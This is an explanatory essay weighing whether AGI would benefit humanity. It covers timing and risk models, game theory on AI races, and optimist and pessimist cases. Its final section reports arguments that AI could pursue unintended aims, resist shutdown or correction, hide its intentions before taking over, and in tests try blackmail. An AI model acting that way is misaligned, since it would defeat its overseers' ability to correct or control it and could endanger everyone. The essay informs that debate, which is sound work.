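# Whether AGI would benefit humanity, and whether it will be built regardless

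## What AGI, net benefit and a prisoner's dilemma mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all human cognitive work at least as well as people do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several large companies have said they intend to build AGI. People who defend the effort often claim both that AGI would on balance be good for humanity and that somebody will build it whatever any single company or country decides. They base the second claim on the idea that the competitors face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other side does, although both would prefer that neither did.

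OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote in its 2018 Charter that its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". It also feared a late-stage race "without time for adequate safety precautions", and promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned and safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), repeated the mission in *Our principles* without defining AGI, and wrote that a good outcome "is not guaranteed".

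### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR's *AGI*, a 2025 briefing from an organisation that tests AI models, lists several other definitions. In a 1997 paper on international security, Mark Gubrud described AI that could replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels in 2023, from "Emerging", which matches unskilled people at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", which outperforms every skilled human. Others set an economic threshold, either $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10% a year. METR itself uses the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even on difficult projects that take months.

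Whether a system counts as AGI depends on the definition. A system that could replace every programmer and lawyer but could not fix a boiler would meet METR's definition but might well fail OpenAI's, since much economically valuable work is physical. A company could also earn $100 billion from systems that nobody would call general.

Much of the confusion about AGI comes from conflating how broad a system's abilities are with how good they are. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, the journalist George Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told him that AGI therefore arrived with language models, and that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence. Joscha Bach, a researcher who worked on AGI before companies took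 up the term, disagrees that current systems qualify, because he says a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the whole internet to learn. The distinction between AGI and superintelligence matters for claims about benefit, because the largest promises (a cure for every disease, an end to ageing) and the largest fears mostly concern superintelligence.

In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that it had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test. Researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI.

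One rough gauge is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI systems real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025, and 15.8% by mid-2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for the model of that name, released in November. That is still short of "most" work, and the index covers only jobs done at a computer, but the score is about sixteen times the best one from little more than a year earlier.

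### Net benefit: for whom, and compared with what

The net benefit of AGI is the expected good minus the expected harm, for a stated group and compared with a stated alternative. "Expected" means that each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. Two people who agree on every fact about AGI can still disagree about whether it is beneficial if they have different groups or alternatives in mind.

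A calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows how much hangs on this. He takes what he calls a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of people now alive count, and compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people alive today have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy whenever

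(1 − x) · 1400 > 40, that is, whenever x < 1 − 40/1400 ≈ 0.97.

On these assumptions, a 90% risk of extinction would be worth taking. The result depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years of remaining life expectancy. If superintelligence raised it only to 60 years, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

Net benefit depends just as much on which people are counted. Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or some 62 million a year, which is about 0.75% of the people now alive. If a successful superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, and only present people count, a year's delay is justified when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. On an impersonal view, which also counts people who may or may not come to exist, the required reduction can be much smaller. If extinction would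 prevent a trillion future people from living (an illustrative figure), a reduction of less than a hundredth of a percentage point is enough to justify the year. Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best on the impersonal view if they make extinction less likely. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to an online forum, he warned that it left out other important factors and could not by itself settle which timing would be best.

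Governments usually reason about a smaller group than either of these. One participant in a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* remarked that voters and governments care relatively little about people in other countries, let alone people not yet conceived. Judging AGI by national benefit also means counting the advantage of getting it before a rival does, which cancels out in a sum over all humanity because one country's gain in relative power is another's loss. So a minister and a philosopher who both call AGI "beneficial" may be counting benefits to different groups.

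Whether AGI is a net benefit also depends on the alternative. The easiest alternative for it to beat is never building AGI. If the alternative is building it later, what people would lose by waiting must be weighed against what safety researchers could achieve in that time. In Bostrom's timing model, the best delay is often a few years, and longer if the starting risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Another alternative is to develop only narrow AI, which is built for particular purposes such as designing drugs. If narrow AI could raise remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 400, the threshold in Bostrom's inequality would drop from 97% to about 71%, even with the same assumptions about superintelligence.

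The standard way to weigh a small chance of disaster is to multiply the size of the loss by its probability and count the result like any other loss. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* uses this method and finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. But in Bostrom's inequality, x can equally stand for the share of humanity that dies at the launch. A 90% chance that everybody dies therefore counts the same as a certainty that 90% of people die, although many people who might be persuaded to take the chance would refuse the certain deaths.

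Bostrom likens superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, and rejects some AI critics' comparison with Russian roulette. The surgery comparison fits individuals, who will all otherwise die, but is much weaker for humanity as a whole, which does not die of old age. A patient also consents to the operation, whereas a developer who launches superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everyone.

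### The prisoner's dilemma

The second claim comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play what is now called a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The mathematician Albert Tucker later illustrated the game with a story. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both serve a moderate sentence, and if both stay silent, both serve a short one. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer sentences than if both had stayed silent.

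In the AGI version, the players are two developers, A and B, who can each hold back or build. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

Table 1: Prisoner's dilemma

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The four payoffs have traditional names. T, the temptation, is what a player gets by building alone (5). R, the reward, is what each gets if both hold back (3). P, the punishment, is what each gets if both build (2). S, the sucker's payoff, is what a player gets by holding back alone (0). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the exact numbers.

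A dominant strategy is a choice that is best whatever the other side does. In Table 1, building is dominant. If B holds back, A gets 5 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 0 by holding back. The same goes for B.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Both players building is an equilibrium, because either one who switched to holding back would fall from 2 to 0. It is the only equilibrium, because when both hold back, either can rise from 3 to 5 by building, and when only one builds, the other can rise from 0 to 2 by building too.

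This reasoning holds even if the players trust each other because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each needs to know only its own payoffs. A developer certain that its rival would hold back would still build, so better information about the rival would not help by itself. The reasoning does assume that the players choose only once and cannot make a binding agreement. Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) starts from such a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, though other modellers dispute that it fits.

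### The stag hunt and deadlock

Changing only R can produce two quite different games. Suppose a world in which nobody builds is worth 6 to each player instead of 3. Each player would then prefer that world to building alone.

Table 2: Stag hunt (R raised from 3 to 6)

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named after a fable about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, though any one of them can leave to chase a hare. Building is dominant in the prisoner's dilemma but not here. A player who expects the other to hold back does better by holding back too (6 against 5), but one who expects the other to build does better by building (2 against 0). The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, both players holding back or both building, and both players prefer the first.

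The outcome depends on what the players believe about each other. If we treat the numbers as true measures of value, and A thinks B will hold back with probability p, then holding back is worth 6p to A and building is worth 5p + 2(1 − p). Holding back is better only when p is above two-thirds. If p is one-half, A would build, even though both players want the same outcome. In this game, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, a reliable way to check on the other side can be enough to stop the race.

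Now suppose instead that a world in which nobody builds is worth only 1.

Table 3: Deadlock (R lowered from 3 to 1)

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

As in Table 1, building is dominant and both players build. But here each player prefers that result to both holding back, so a treaty against building would leave both worse off. The political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gives the example of two superpowers that both prefer an arms race to arms control. He adds that if even one side prefers mutual defection, no agreement can benefit both.

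An observer who saw only that both sides were building could not tell Table 1 from Table 3, or from a stag hunt in which cooperation had failed. Oye passes on the advice that anyone studying a conflict should consider deadlock before asking why the parties failed to realise a common interest, since they may not have one.

### How the two claims bear on each other

A prisoner's dilemma requires that every player prefer nobody building to everybody racing. Someone who thinks AGI would be good for every player, even if they race to build it, ranks P (everybody races) above R (nobody builds), which makes the game a deadlock. On that view, there is no reason to want the race stopped. A developer who says "we would stop if the others did" concedes that it considers a world without AGI better than the one the race is producing. Both claims support building AGI, but in their simplest forms they cannot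 both be true of the same players.

A person can consistently believe both that AGI would benefit humanity and that the race to build it is a prisoner's dilemma. They may prefer AGI built carefully to no AGI, and no AGI to AGI built in a hurry. AGI is then good in principle, but the benefit depends on building it carefully, and the competitors are expected to rush. Or the players' interests may differ from everyone else's. In Tucker's story, the public may be well served when both prisoners confess. Similarly, shoppers gain from a price war that ruins two shops, and AI companies could lose money in a race that benefits their customers. Payoffs in a game table represent only the players' preferences, so whether humanity gains has to be worked out separately.

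The claim that AGI will be built regardless is also a prediction, and the prisoner's dilemma supports only part of it. The model implies that each player will try to build AGI if they choose only once and there is no binding agreement, but not that any of them will succeed. Repeating the game can also change the result. In comments on Flood's report, John Nash observed that if the game goes on indefinitely, players can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect permanently after any betrayal.

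The conclusion "so we should build it" needs a further premise. For a developer concerned only with its own payoff, the premise is that P is greater than S, meaning that it does better as one of two builders than by holding back while the other builds. A developer that claims to act for humanity needs the premise that the world is better off with it in the race. Its own AGI would have to be safer than a rival's, or its influence on the rest of the field good enough, to outweigh the extra haste that one more competitor brings. OpenAI offered a premise of this sort in the Charter, where it argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. But under its promise to assist a safety-conscious rival, the news that such a rival is about to build AGI would be a reason for OpenAI to stop competing.

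## The case that AGI would benefit humanity and that delay has a cost

People who expect AGI to benefit humanity argue mainly that it could advance research. Scientists and engineers are scarce and take decades to train. If software could do the same thinking for the price of chips and electricity, the world could do far more research, and the better medicine and technology that resulted would make people healthier and richer. On this view, every year of delay does harm, because people die that year of diseases AGI might have cured.

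### Cheap thinking

In his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones says that AI can raise output by helping to make goods and by helping to make ideas. A machine tool serves one factory, but every hospital in the world can use the same vaccine recipe at once, so faster discovery can raise incomes everywhere. Growth also compounds, so income that doubles in 35 years at 2% a year would double in about seven at 10%.

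Altman has made this argument for years. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he predicted that AI would push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero, and he proposed taxing companies and land to give every American adult a share of the proceeds. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he expected the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity, and imagined researchers doing a decade's work in a year or even a month. He wrote that developers should first solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to act on what people really want), and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in anyone's hands.

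The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, makes a more sweeping case in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He argues that human intelligence improves almost everything people do, so machines that add to everyone's intelligence will do the same. He expects every child to have a patient tutor and every scientist a tireless assistant. The journalist Rachel Shin (2023) summed up this vision as a utopia of shared wealth and great productivity. Andreessen ranks AI at least as high as electricity and microchips, and the trade publication NAB Amplify reports that he therefore considers developing it a moral obligation.

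Andreessen expects no lasting loss of jobs, because higher productivity lowers prices and leaves people with money to spend on other things, which other people must then produce. This has been true of past machines, but the argument is weaker for AGI, which by definition could do most of the new work as well. He also dismisses the fear that AI will kill people as a category error, on the grounds that AI is code and has no motives. His essay is therefore a case for the size of the benefit, with little attempt to weigh it against a chance of disaster.

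### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a much more detailed account in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He dislikes the term AGI and uses "powerful AI" instead. By this he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on its own for weeks, can direct laboratory equipment, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He asks what such a system would achieve in its first five to ten years.

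The answer depends on what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much faster a task goes when the one doing it is smarter. He lists five limits on those returns. Cells take time to grow and machines take time to build. Some questions need data that nobody has, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and habits slow change, and physics makes some things impossible. He therefore rejects the idea that superhuman AI would transform the world within days.

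In biology, though, Amodei thinks the returns are high. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress. He believes a lack of talent holds these discoveries back, since the same few researchers tend to make them and they often come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He does not expect a hundredfold increase, since some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time.

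Even a tenfold speedup would be hard to achieve. If waiting for experiments takes up 20% of a research project's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project runs only five times as fast. To make it run ten times as fast, researchers would also have to halve the waiting. Amodei argues that AI could run many projects side by side and invent methods that need fewer experiments. He also argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so only a very large study can detect their effects. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which worked well, in nine months.

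Amodei's predictions include the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths and cases, cures for most mental illness, and a doubling of the human lifespan to 150 years. Compressing a century of progress at the current rate would not be enough to fulfil the cancer prediction. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% cut would take almost 150 years. He extrapolates the lifespan prediction from the twentieth century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75. He acknowledges that most of that rise came from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, and that slowing ageing would require quite different treatments.

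Amodei wrote an essay about what would follow if everything went right. He later said in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it pictured a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks, and in 2026 he called for AI development to slow down. Judging whether the benefits justify the risks, and whether they do so now, requires including both in the same calculation.

### What a year of delay costs

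The simplest calculation can be done by hand, starting from the 0.75% of living people who die each year. Suppose that developers can launch a superintelligence today with probability p of killing everyone, or wait a year for safety research to lower that probability to q. Suppose also that a successful launch would end nearly all deaths from disease and ageing. If we ignore the value of the extra year itself, which is small beside the centuries at stake, waiting is better for people now alive when

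0.9925 · (1 − q) > 1 − p.

The left side is the share of them expected to survive both the year and the launch. If p is 1%, the year must lower the risk by about 0.75 percentage points. If p is 20%, q must be below 19.4%, a reduction of about 0.6 points. If p is 80%, a reduction of 0.15 points is enough. People who die during the year lose out from waiting only if the launch would have succeeded, so the more dangerous the launch, the smaller the reduction in risk needed to make a delay worthwhile.

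Whether a year of research achieves this depends on how fast it lowers the risk. If each year removes a tenth of the remaining risk, a risk of 20% falls to 18%, and that two-point reduction is more than three times what is needed. A risk of 5% falls only to 4.5%, which is not quite enough. Another year of waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 7%, so on these assumptions, developers who start at 20% should wait about ten years.

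### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's 97% risk threshold for launching now rather than never would fall to about 67% if we used Amodei's 150-year lifespan. A typical 30-year-old would then have 120 years left after a launch, compared with 40 without a launch, which gives 1 − 40/120. A better quality of life would raise the threshold. If life after the launch lasted 1,400 years and was also twice as good, the threshold would be 98.6%. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom objected to calling such risks "acceptable", because the simple model measures only whether life expectancy goes up.

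His next model lets developers choose when to launch. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before the launch and m₁ the yearly risk after a successful one. Let r be the rate at which safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe, which starts at p. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after

t = (1/r) · ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ] years,

or at once if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%, and m₁ at 1/1400, or 0.07%. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105. With a starting risk of 20%, the bracket comes to 1.074, its logarithm is 0.071, and the best delay is 0.67 years, or eight months.

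The table shows how the answers change as Bostrom adds assumptions. The delays are his figures, and the thresholds in the second column follow from his formulas.

Table 4: Launching now, later or never, if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year

| Assumptions | Highest risk at which now beats never | Best delay, 20% starting risk | Best delay, 50% starting risk | Best delay, 80% starting risk |
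|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Same discounting, and life after launch is twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Same again, and extra life has diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting matters a lot because most of the promised years of life are far away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years today, compared with 18 for an ordinary remaining life expectancy of 40 years. If life after the launch were twice as good, its discounted value would double from 33, which favours an earlier launch.

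Diminishing value means an extra decade is worth more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. Bostrom represents this by raising the amount of life to the power 0.74, a figure based on studies of how people value their health. Someone with those preferences would refuse a coin toss between immediate death and twice as much life, but would accept it for anything above about 2.55 times as much. Readers who would refuse that bet too are more cautious than the model. Even with this adjustment, if the risk that everyone dies starts at 50% or 80%, people should launch when it has fallen to about 21%.

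The table also shows that launching AGI now can be better than never launching it but worse than launching it later. At a starting risk of 20%, launching now beats never launching in every row, but waiting is better still in three of the four. At 50%, launching now beats never launching in three rows, and the best choice in all four is to wait between 6 and 12 years. Most of the optimists' arguments compare a world with AGI to a world without it, so they don't settle whether it should come this year or ten years from now.

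At a starting risk of 50% and without discounting, the best delay is longer when safety research moves at a moderate speed than when it is very slow or very fast. If research removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year, waiting achieves so little that it is best to launch at once. At 10% a year the best delay is 9.4 years, and at 50% it falls to 3.9 years because the work is soon done. Discounting gives strange results when progress is very slow. If research removes 0.1% of the risk a year and people discount at 3%, the best delay is 142 years, by which time everyone the model counts would be dead. Bostrom's table also contains a misprint, as a reader who reprogrammed the model pointed out. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, it lists a delay of 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.

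A bigger problem is the value of m₀, a constant 2.5% annual risk of death. That risk does give an average of 40 more years of life, but real deaths are concentrated in old age, and only about 0.75% of people die each year. For a short delay, the model therefore counts more than three times as many deaths as would occur. With 0.75% in the formula and the other assumptions of the first row unchanged, the best delay at a 20% risk rises from eight months to about 11 years. The true figure is somewhat lower, because the people now alive would age during the delay and die at a faster rate. It is still close to the ten years of the hand calculation, so this correction alone is enough to change the model's recommendation from launching almost immediately to waiting about a decade.

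Bostrom's preferred strategy, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comes from a more elaborate version of his model, in which researchers learn most once they have the finished system to study. In one scenario, AGI is ready and safety work reduces the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. Bostrom would launch after 1.3 years, when a risk that started at 20% has fallen to about 10.5%. If AGI were still five years away and people could speed it up, he would have them build it at once and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

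The rates of progress in this version are assumptions, and nobody has measured how much safer a finished AGI would become in its first months of study. The strategy also depends on developers pausing. If they hurried and competition then kept them from stopping, they would launch at a risk of 20% instead of 10.5%. Bostrom puts the leading developer's advantage over its rivals at a few months, which is shorter than the pause he wants. He also considers safety tests in which a system's chance of failing equals its actual risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five, and in the scenario above such tests lower the average risk at launch only from 22.9% to 20.6%.

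He adds that a badly run pause could do harm beyond the lives lost while waiting. It could move the work to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, AI might advance suddenly when it ended. A pause might also become permanent, so that the benefits never arrived.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Bostrom's calculations are about the length and quality of life. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much risk is worth taking for economic growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A planner decides how many years to run it before switching it off for good, after which consumption stays constant.

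Another year of AI is worth having as long as 10% more consumption is worth more than a 1% chance of losing everything. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption (10% divided by 1%). Jones starts with a year of life worth six times a year's consumption. A common American figure for the value of a life is $10 million, or $250,000 a year over 40 remaining years, which is about six times what an average person consumes in a year.

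The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a standard assumption in economics, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, well-being is then 6 + ln c, and a year of life is worth 6 + ln c times a year's consumption. That multiple reaches ten when ln c is 4, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. Over that time, consumption rises about 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

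Under another standard assumption, each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the one before. Well-being is then 7 − 1/c, and a year of life is worth 7c − 1 times a year's consumption. This reaches ten when c is 1.57, so the planner should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. The two assumptions about the value of money therefore give acceptable risks of 33% and 4% from the same facts about AI. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should stop when a year of life is worth five times a year's consumption. It is already worth six times, so the planner should never start under either assumption.

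Under the second assumption, well-being is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Even infinite wealth would therefore justify a single gamble only if the chance of extinction were below one in seven, or about 14%. Longer life can justify a larger risk because it adds whole years, not just more consumption within each year. To someone who wants to maximise life expectancy, going from 40 remaining years to 80 is worth a risk of up to 50%. Bostrom notes in his summary of Jones's work that the tolerable risk rises greatly once AI also lowers death rates. The argument for accepting large risks therefore depends mostly on medicine, particularly treatments for ageing, which are among Amodei's more speculative predictions.

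Tom Houlden extended Jones's model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) to include growth without AI and the safety that a pause might provide. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code and said the corrected version showed a pause to be the best choice in some cases where the original had not.

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI can be justified even if future generations are given no weight. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to reduce a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per person.

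The shape of the utility function matters much less for spending on safety research, because the sums are small compared with people's incomes. The case for spending depends instead on the value of a life and how much safety the money buys. One per cent of American GDP is about $860 per person a year, or $8,600 over a decade. At $10 million a life, that is worth spending if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.086 percentage points. It also avoids the main drawback of delay, since nobody has to wait for the benefits while the research goes on.

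### Future people, unequal gains and consent

All these calculations count only people now alive. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues for accepting very long delays because it counts everyone who might ever live. If humanity could spread among the galaxies, which last for billions of years, and survive there for one billion, a delay of ten million years would lose only 1% of that future. The delay would therefore be worth accepting to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If only people now alive count, the same reduction in risk would justify a delay of little more than one year.

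In the online discussion of his 2026 paper, Bostrom said he does not think the narrower view is correct all things considered, though it may be part of a more plausible view. One critic answered that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to gamble the whole future on a slim hope of immortality. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected that even people now alive want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves, because they also want their children to do well and the world to continue.

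A small concern for the future greatly changes the result. The reader who found the misprint also calculated the delay if people were willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. At a starting risk of 20%, with safety work removing 10% of it each year, the delay rises from 8 months to 11 years. Each person's life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, still about 25 times what it is today.

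The calculations also assume that everyone shares in the gains. If a successful launch gave 1,400 years of life to a tenth of humanity and left everyone else with 40, the average would be 176 years, and Bostrom's first inequality would still allow a risk of up to 77%. But the other nine-tenths would be taking that risk without gaining any years. Bostrom argues that poor and sick people should want AGI sooner than comfortable people do because they have less to lose and more to gain, but this is true only if the treatments reach them.

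Amodei is less confident that the benefits will reach poor countries than he is about the discoveries themselves. He guesses that perhaps half the health benefits could reach the poorest countries within five to ten years, and says it would be a terrible moral failure to leave those countries behind. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is growth of 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of $2,000 a person, that growth would give about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so reaching roughly China's level would take the full ten years.

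One objection is that most people have not consented to the risk. Bostrom replies that his analysis can inform the decision whoever ought to make it. Some optimists answer that delay also kills people without their consent. Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that deaths are a form of murder if AI could have prevented them but was held back. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one participant compared a government that blocks medical progress to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head during an operation. Another replied that disease causes the deaths, and that whoever slows research only fails to provide a benefit. Anyone who accepts this reply cannot count a death from disease as equal to a death from AI, as the delay calculation does, and would require a much larger benefit before allowing AGI to be launched.

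The best launch date also differs from person to person. In a rich country, an 80-year-old has about a 5% chance of dying within a year, and a ten-year-old about 0.01%. By the hand calculation, if the launch would be fairly safe, a year's delay has to lower the risk by about five percentage points to be worth it for the 80-year-old, and by about a hundredth of a point for the child. People also don't always want what would benefit them according to the model. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and so has more to gain from haste than most people, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

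## The case that AGI would do more harm than good

The calculations about when to launch AGI take the probability of disaster as given. Most people who think AGI would do more harm than good believe this probability is high, or that things could go badly wrong even if everyone survived the launch. They argue that people could lose control of AI, institutions could stop needing people, a few owners could gain power over everyone else, and small groups could use AI to kill on a huge scale. Some also doubt that the promised benefits require AGI, or that AGI would deliver them.

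### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend, in ways people cannot stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this is the default result of building superintelligence. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that has studied the problem for two decades, and Soares is its president. Their reasoning, which AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) and MIRI's *The Problem* both set out, has four premises:

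1. Developers do not write an AI's aims. They train it to produce outputs that score well, and the aims it ends up with will differ from the ones they wanted.
2. An AI that can complete long, difficult projects pursues its aims persistently. For almost any aim, it helps to gain resources and to keep running.
3. A superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to stop it.
4. Developers could not learn from their mistakes, because the first serious one would kill everyone.

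Therefore, if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the likely result is human extinction.

The claim about aims is based on how models are trained. A model starts as billions of random numbers, called weights. A program gives it an input, checks the output, and adjusts each weight slightly to make the right answer more likely. After billions of repetitions the model works well, but nobody chose its weights and nobody can read its aims from them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to growing a plant without understanding its DNA.

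Some people who argue that AGI would do more harm than good use evolution to show how training could give an AI unintended aims. Evolution led people to seek energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sweetness, but people later made sucralose, which tastes sweet and contains no energy. Similarly, training an AI to win human approval might give it some other aim that happened to go with approval during training. With enough power, the AI could satisfy that aim in ways that do people no good, such as drugging them so that they express happiness.

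An AI could be dangerous without hating anyone. MIRI cites Stockfish, a chess program that captures its opponent's pieces only because this helps it win. An AI with a long-term project would have similar reasons to stop people from switching it off or changing its aims. MIRI pictures a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people do, and so fit almost 200 years of thought into a week. Some optimists hope that such an AI would still trade with people, since in economic theory even a party that is better at everything can gain from trade. MIRI replies that once people had cars, they stopped "trading" with horses and turned the surplus horses into glue.

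This argument assumes that intelligence has high returns, as does Amodei's prediction of a compressed century. Slow experiments would hold back an AI trying to build weapons as well as one trying to cure cancer. Someone who expects rapid cures therefore can't easily dismiss the danger on the grounds that thinking alone achieves little.

The best reply is that developers can already steer their models fairly well, and that the risk depends on how they build the next ones. *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* compares current models to the world's smartest 12-year-old, very nice and a little naive, and points out that they have stayed nice as training has intensified. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from human writing and do not pursue one narrow goal. Yudkowsky answers that a superintelligence with a hundred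 goals that leave out human welfare is as dangerous as one with a single such goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reply, in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, on the book's website, that good behaviour in ordinary use is weak evidence. An AI that really wanted to help and an AI with stranger aims would both be helpful most of the time. Only unusual situations can tell them apart, and in some of those, models have tried blackmail. But a theory that discounts good behaviour is hard to test. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called their critique "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", and it appears among the book's main critiques in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*

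Much of the disagreement is about whether safety methods that work on weak AI would still work on AI strong enough to take over. In the online comments on *The Problem*, a defender of MIRI's view compared developers to people raising a dragon in a city. What they learn from the harmless baby may not apply to the adult, and their first mistake with the adult burns down the city. If 24 things change as the dragon grows, and its keepers notice 12 early and foresee six more, the other six will still surprise them. A critic replied that a change of conditions alone does not show that a method will fail, since a machine that works in America usually works in Australia too. The critic agreed that the change would matter a great deal if the AI was already hiding its intentions and waiting for a chance to act.

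One participant estimated that an AI takeover would be about a third as likely if AI stayed near human level for three years before far surpassing it, because researchers could use that time to study the AI and use it for safety work.

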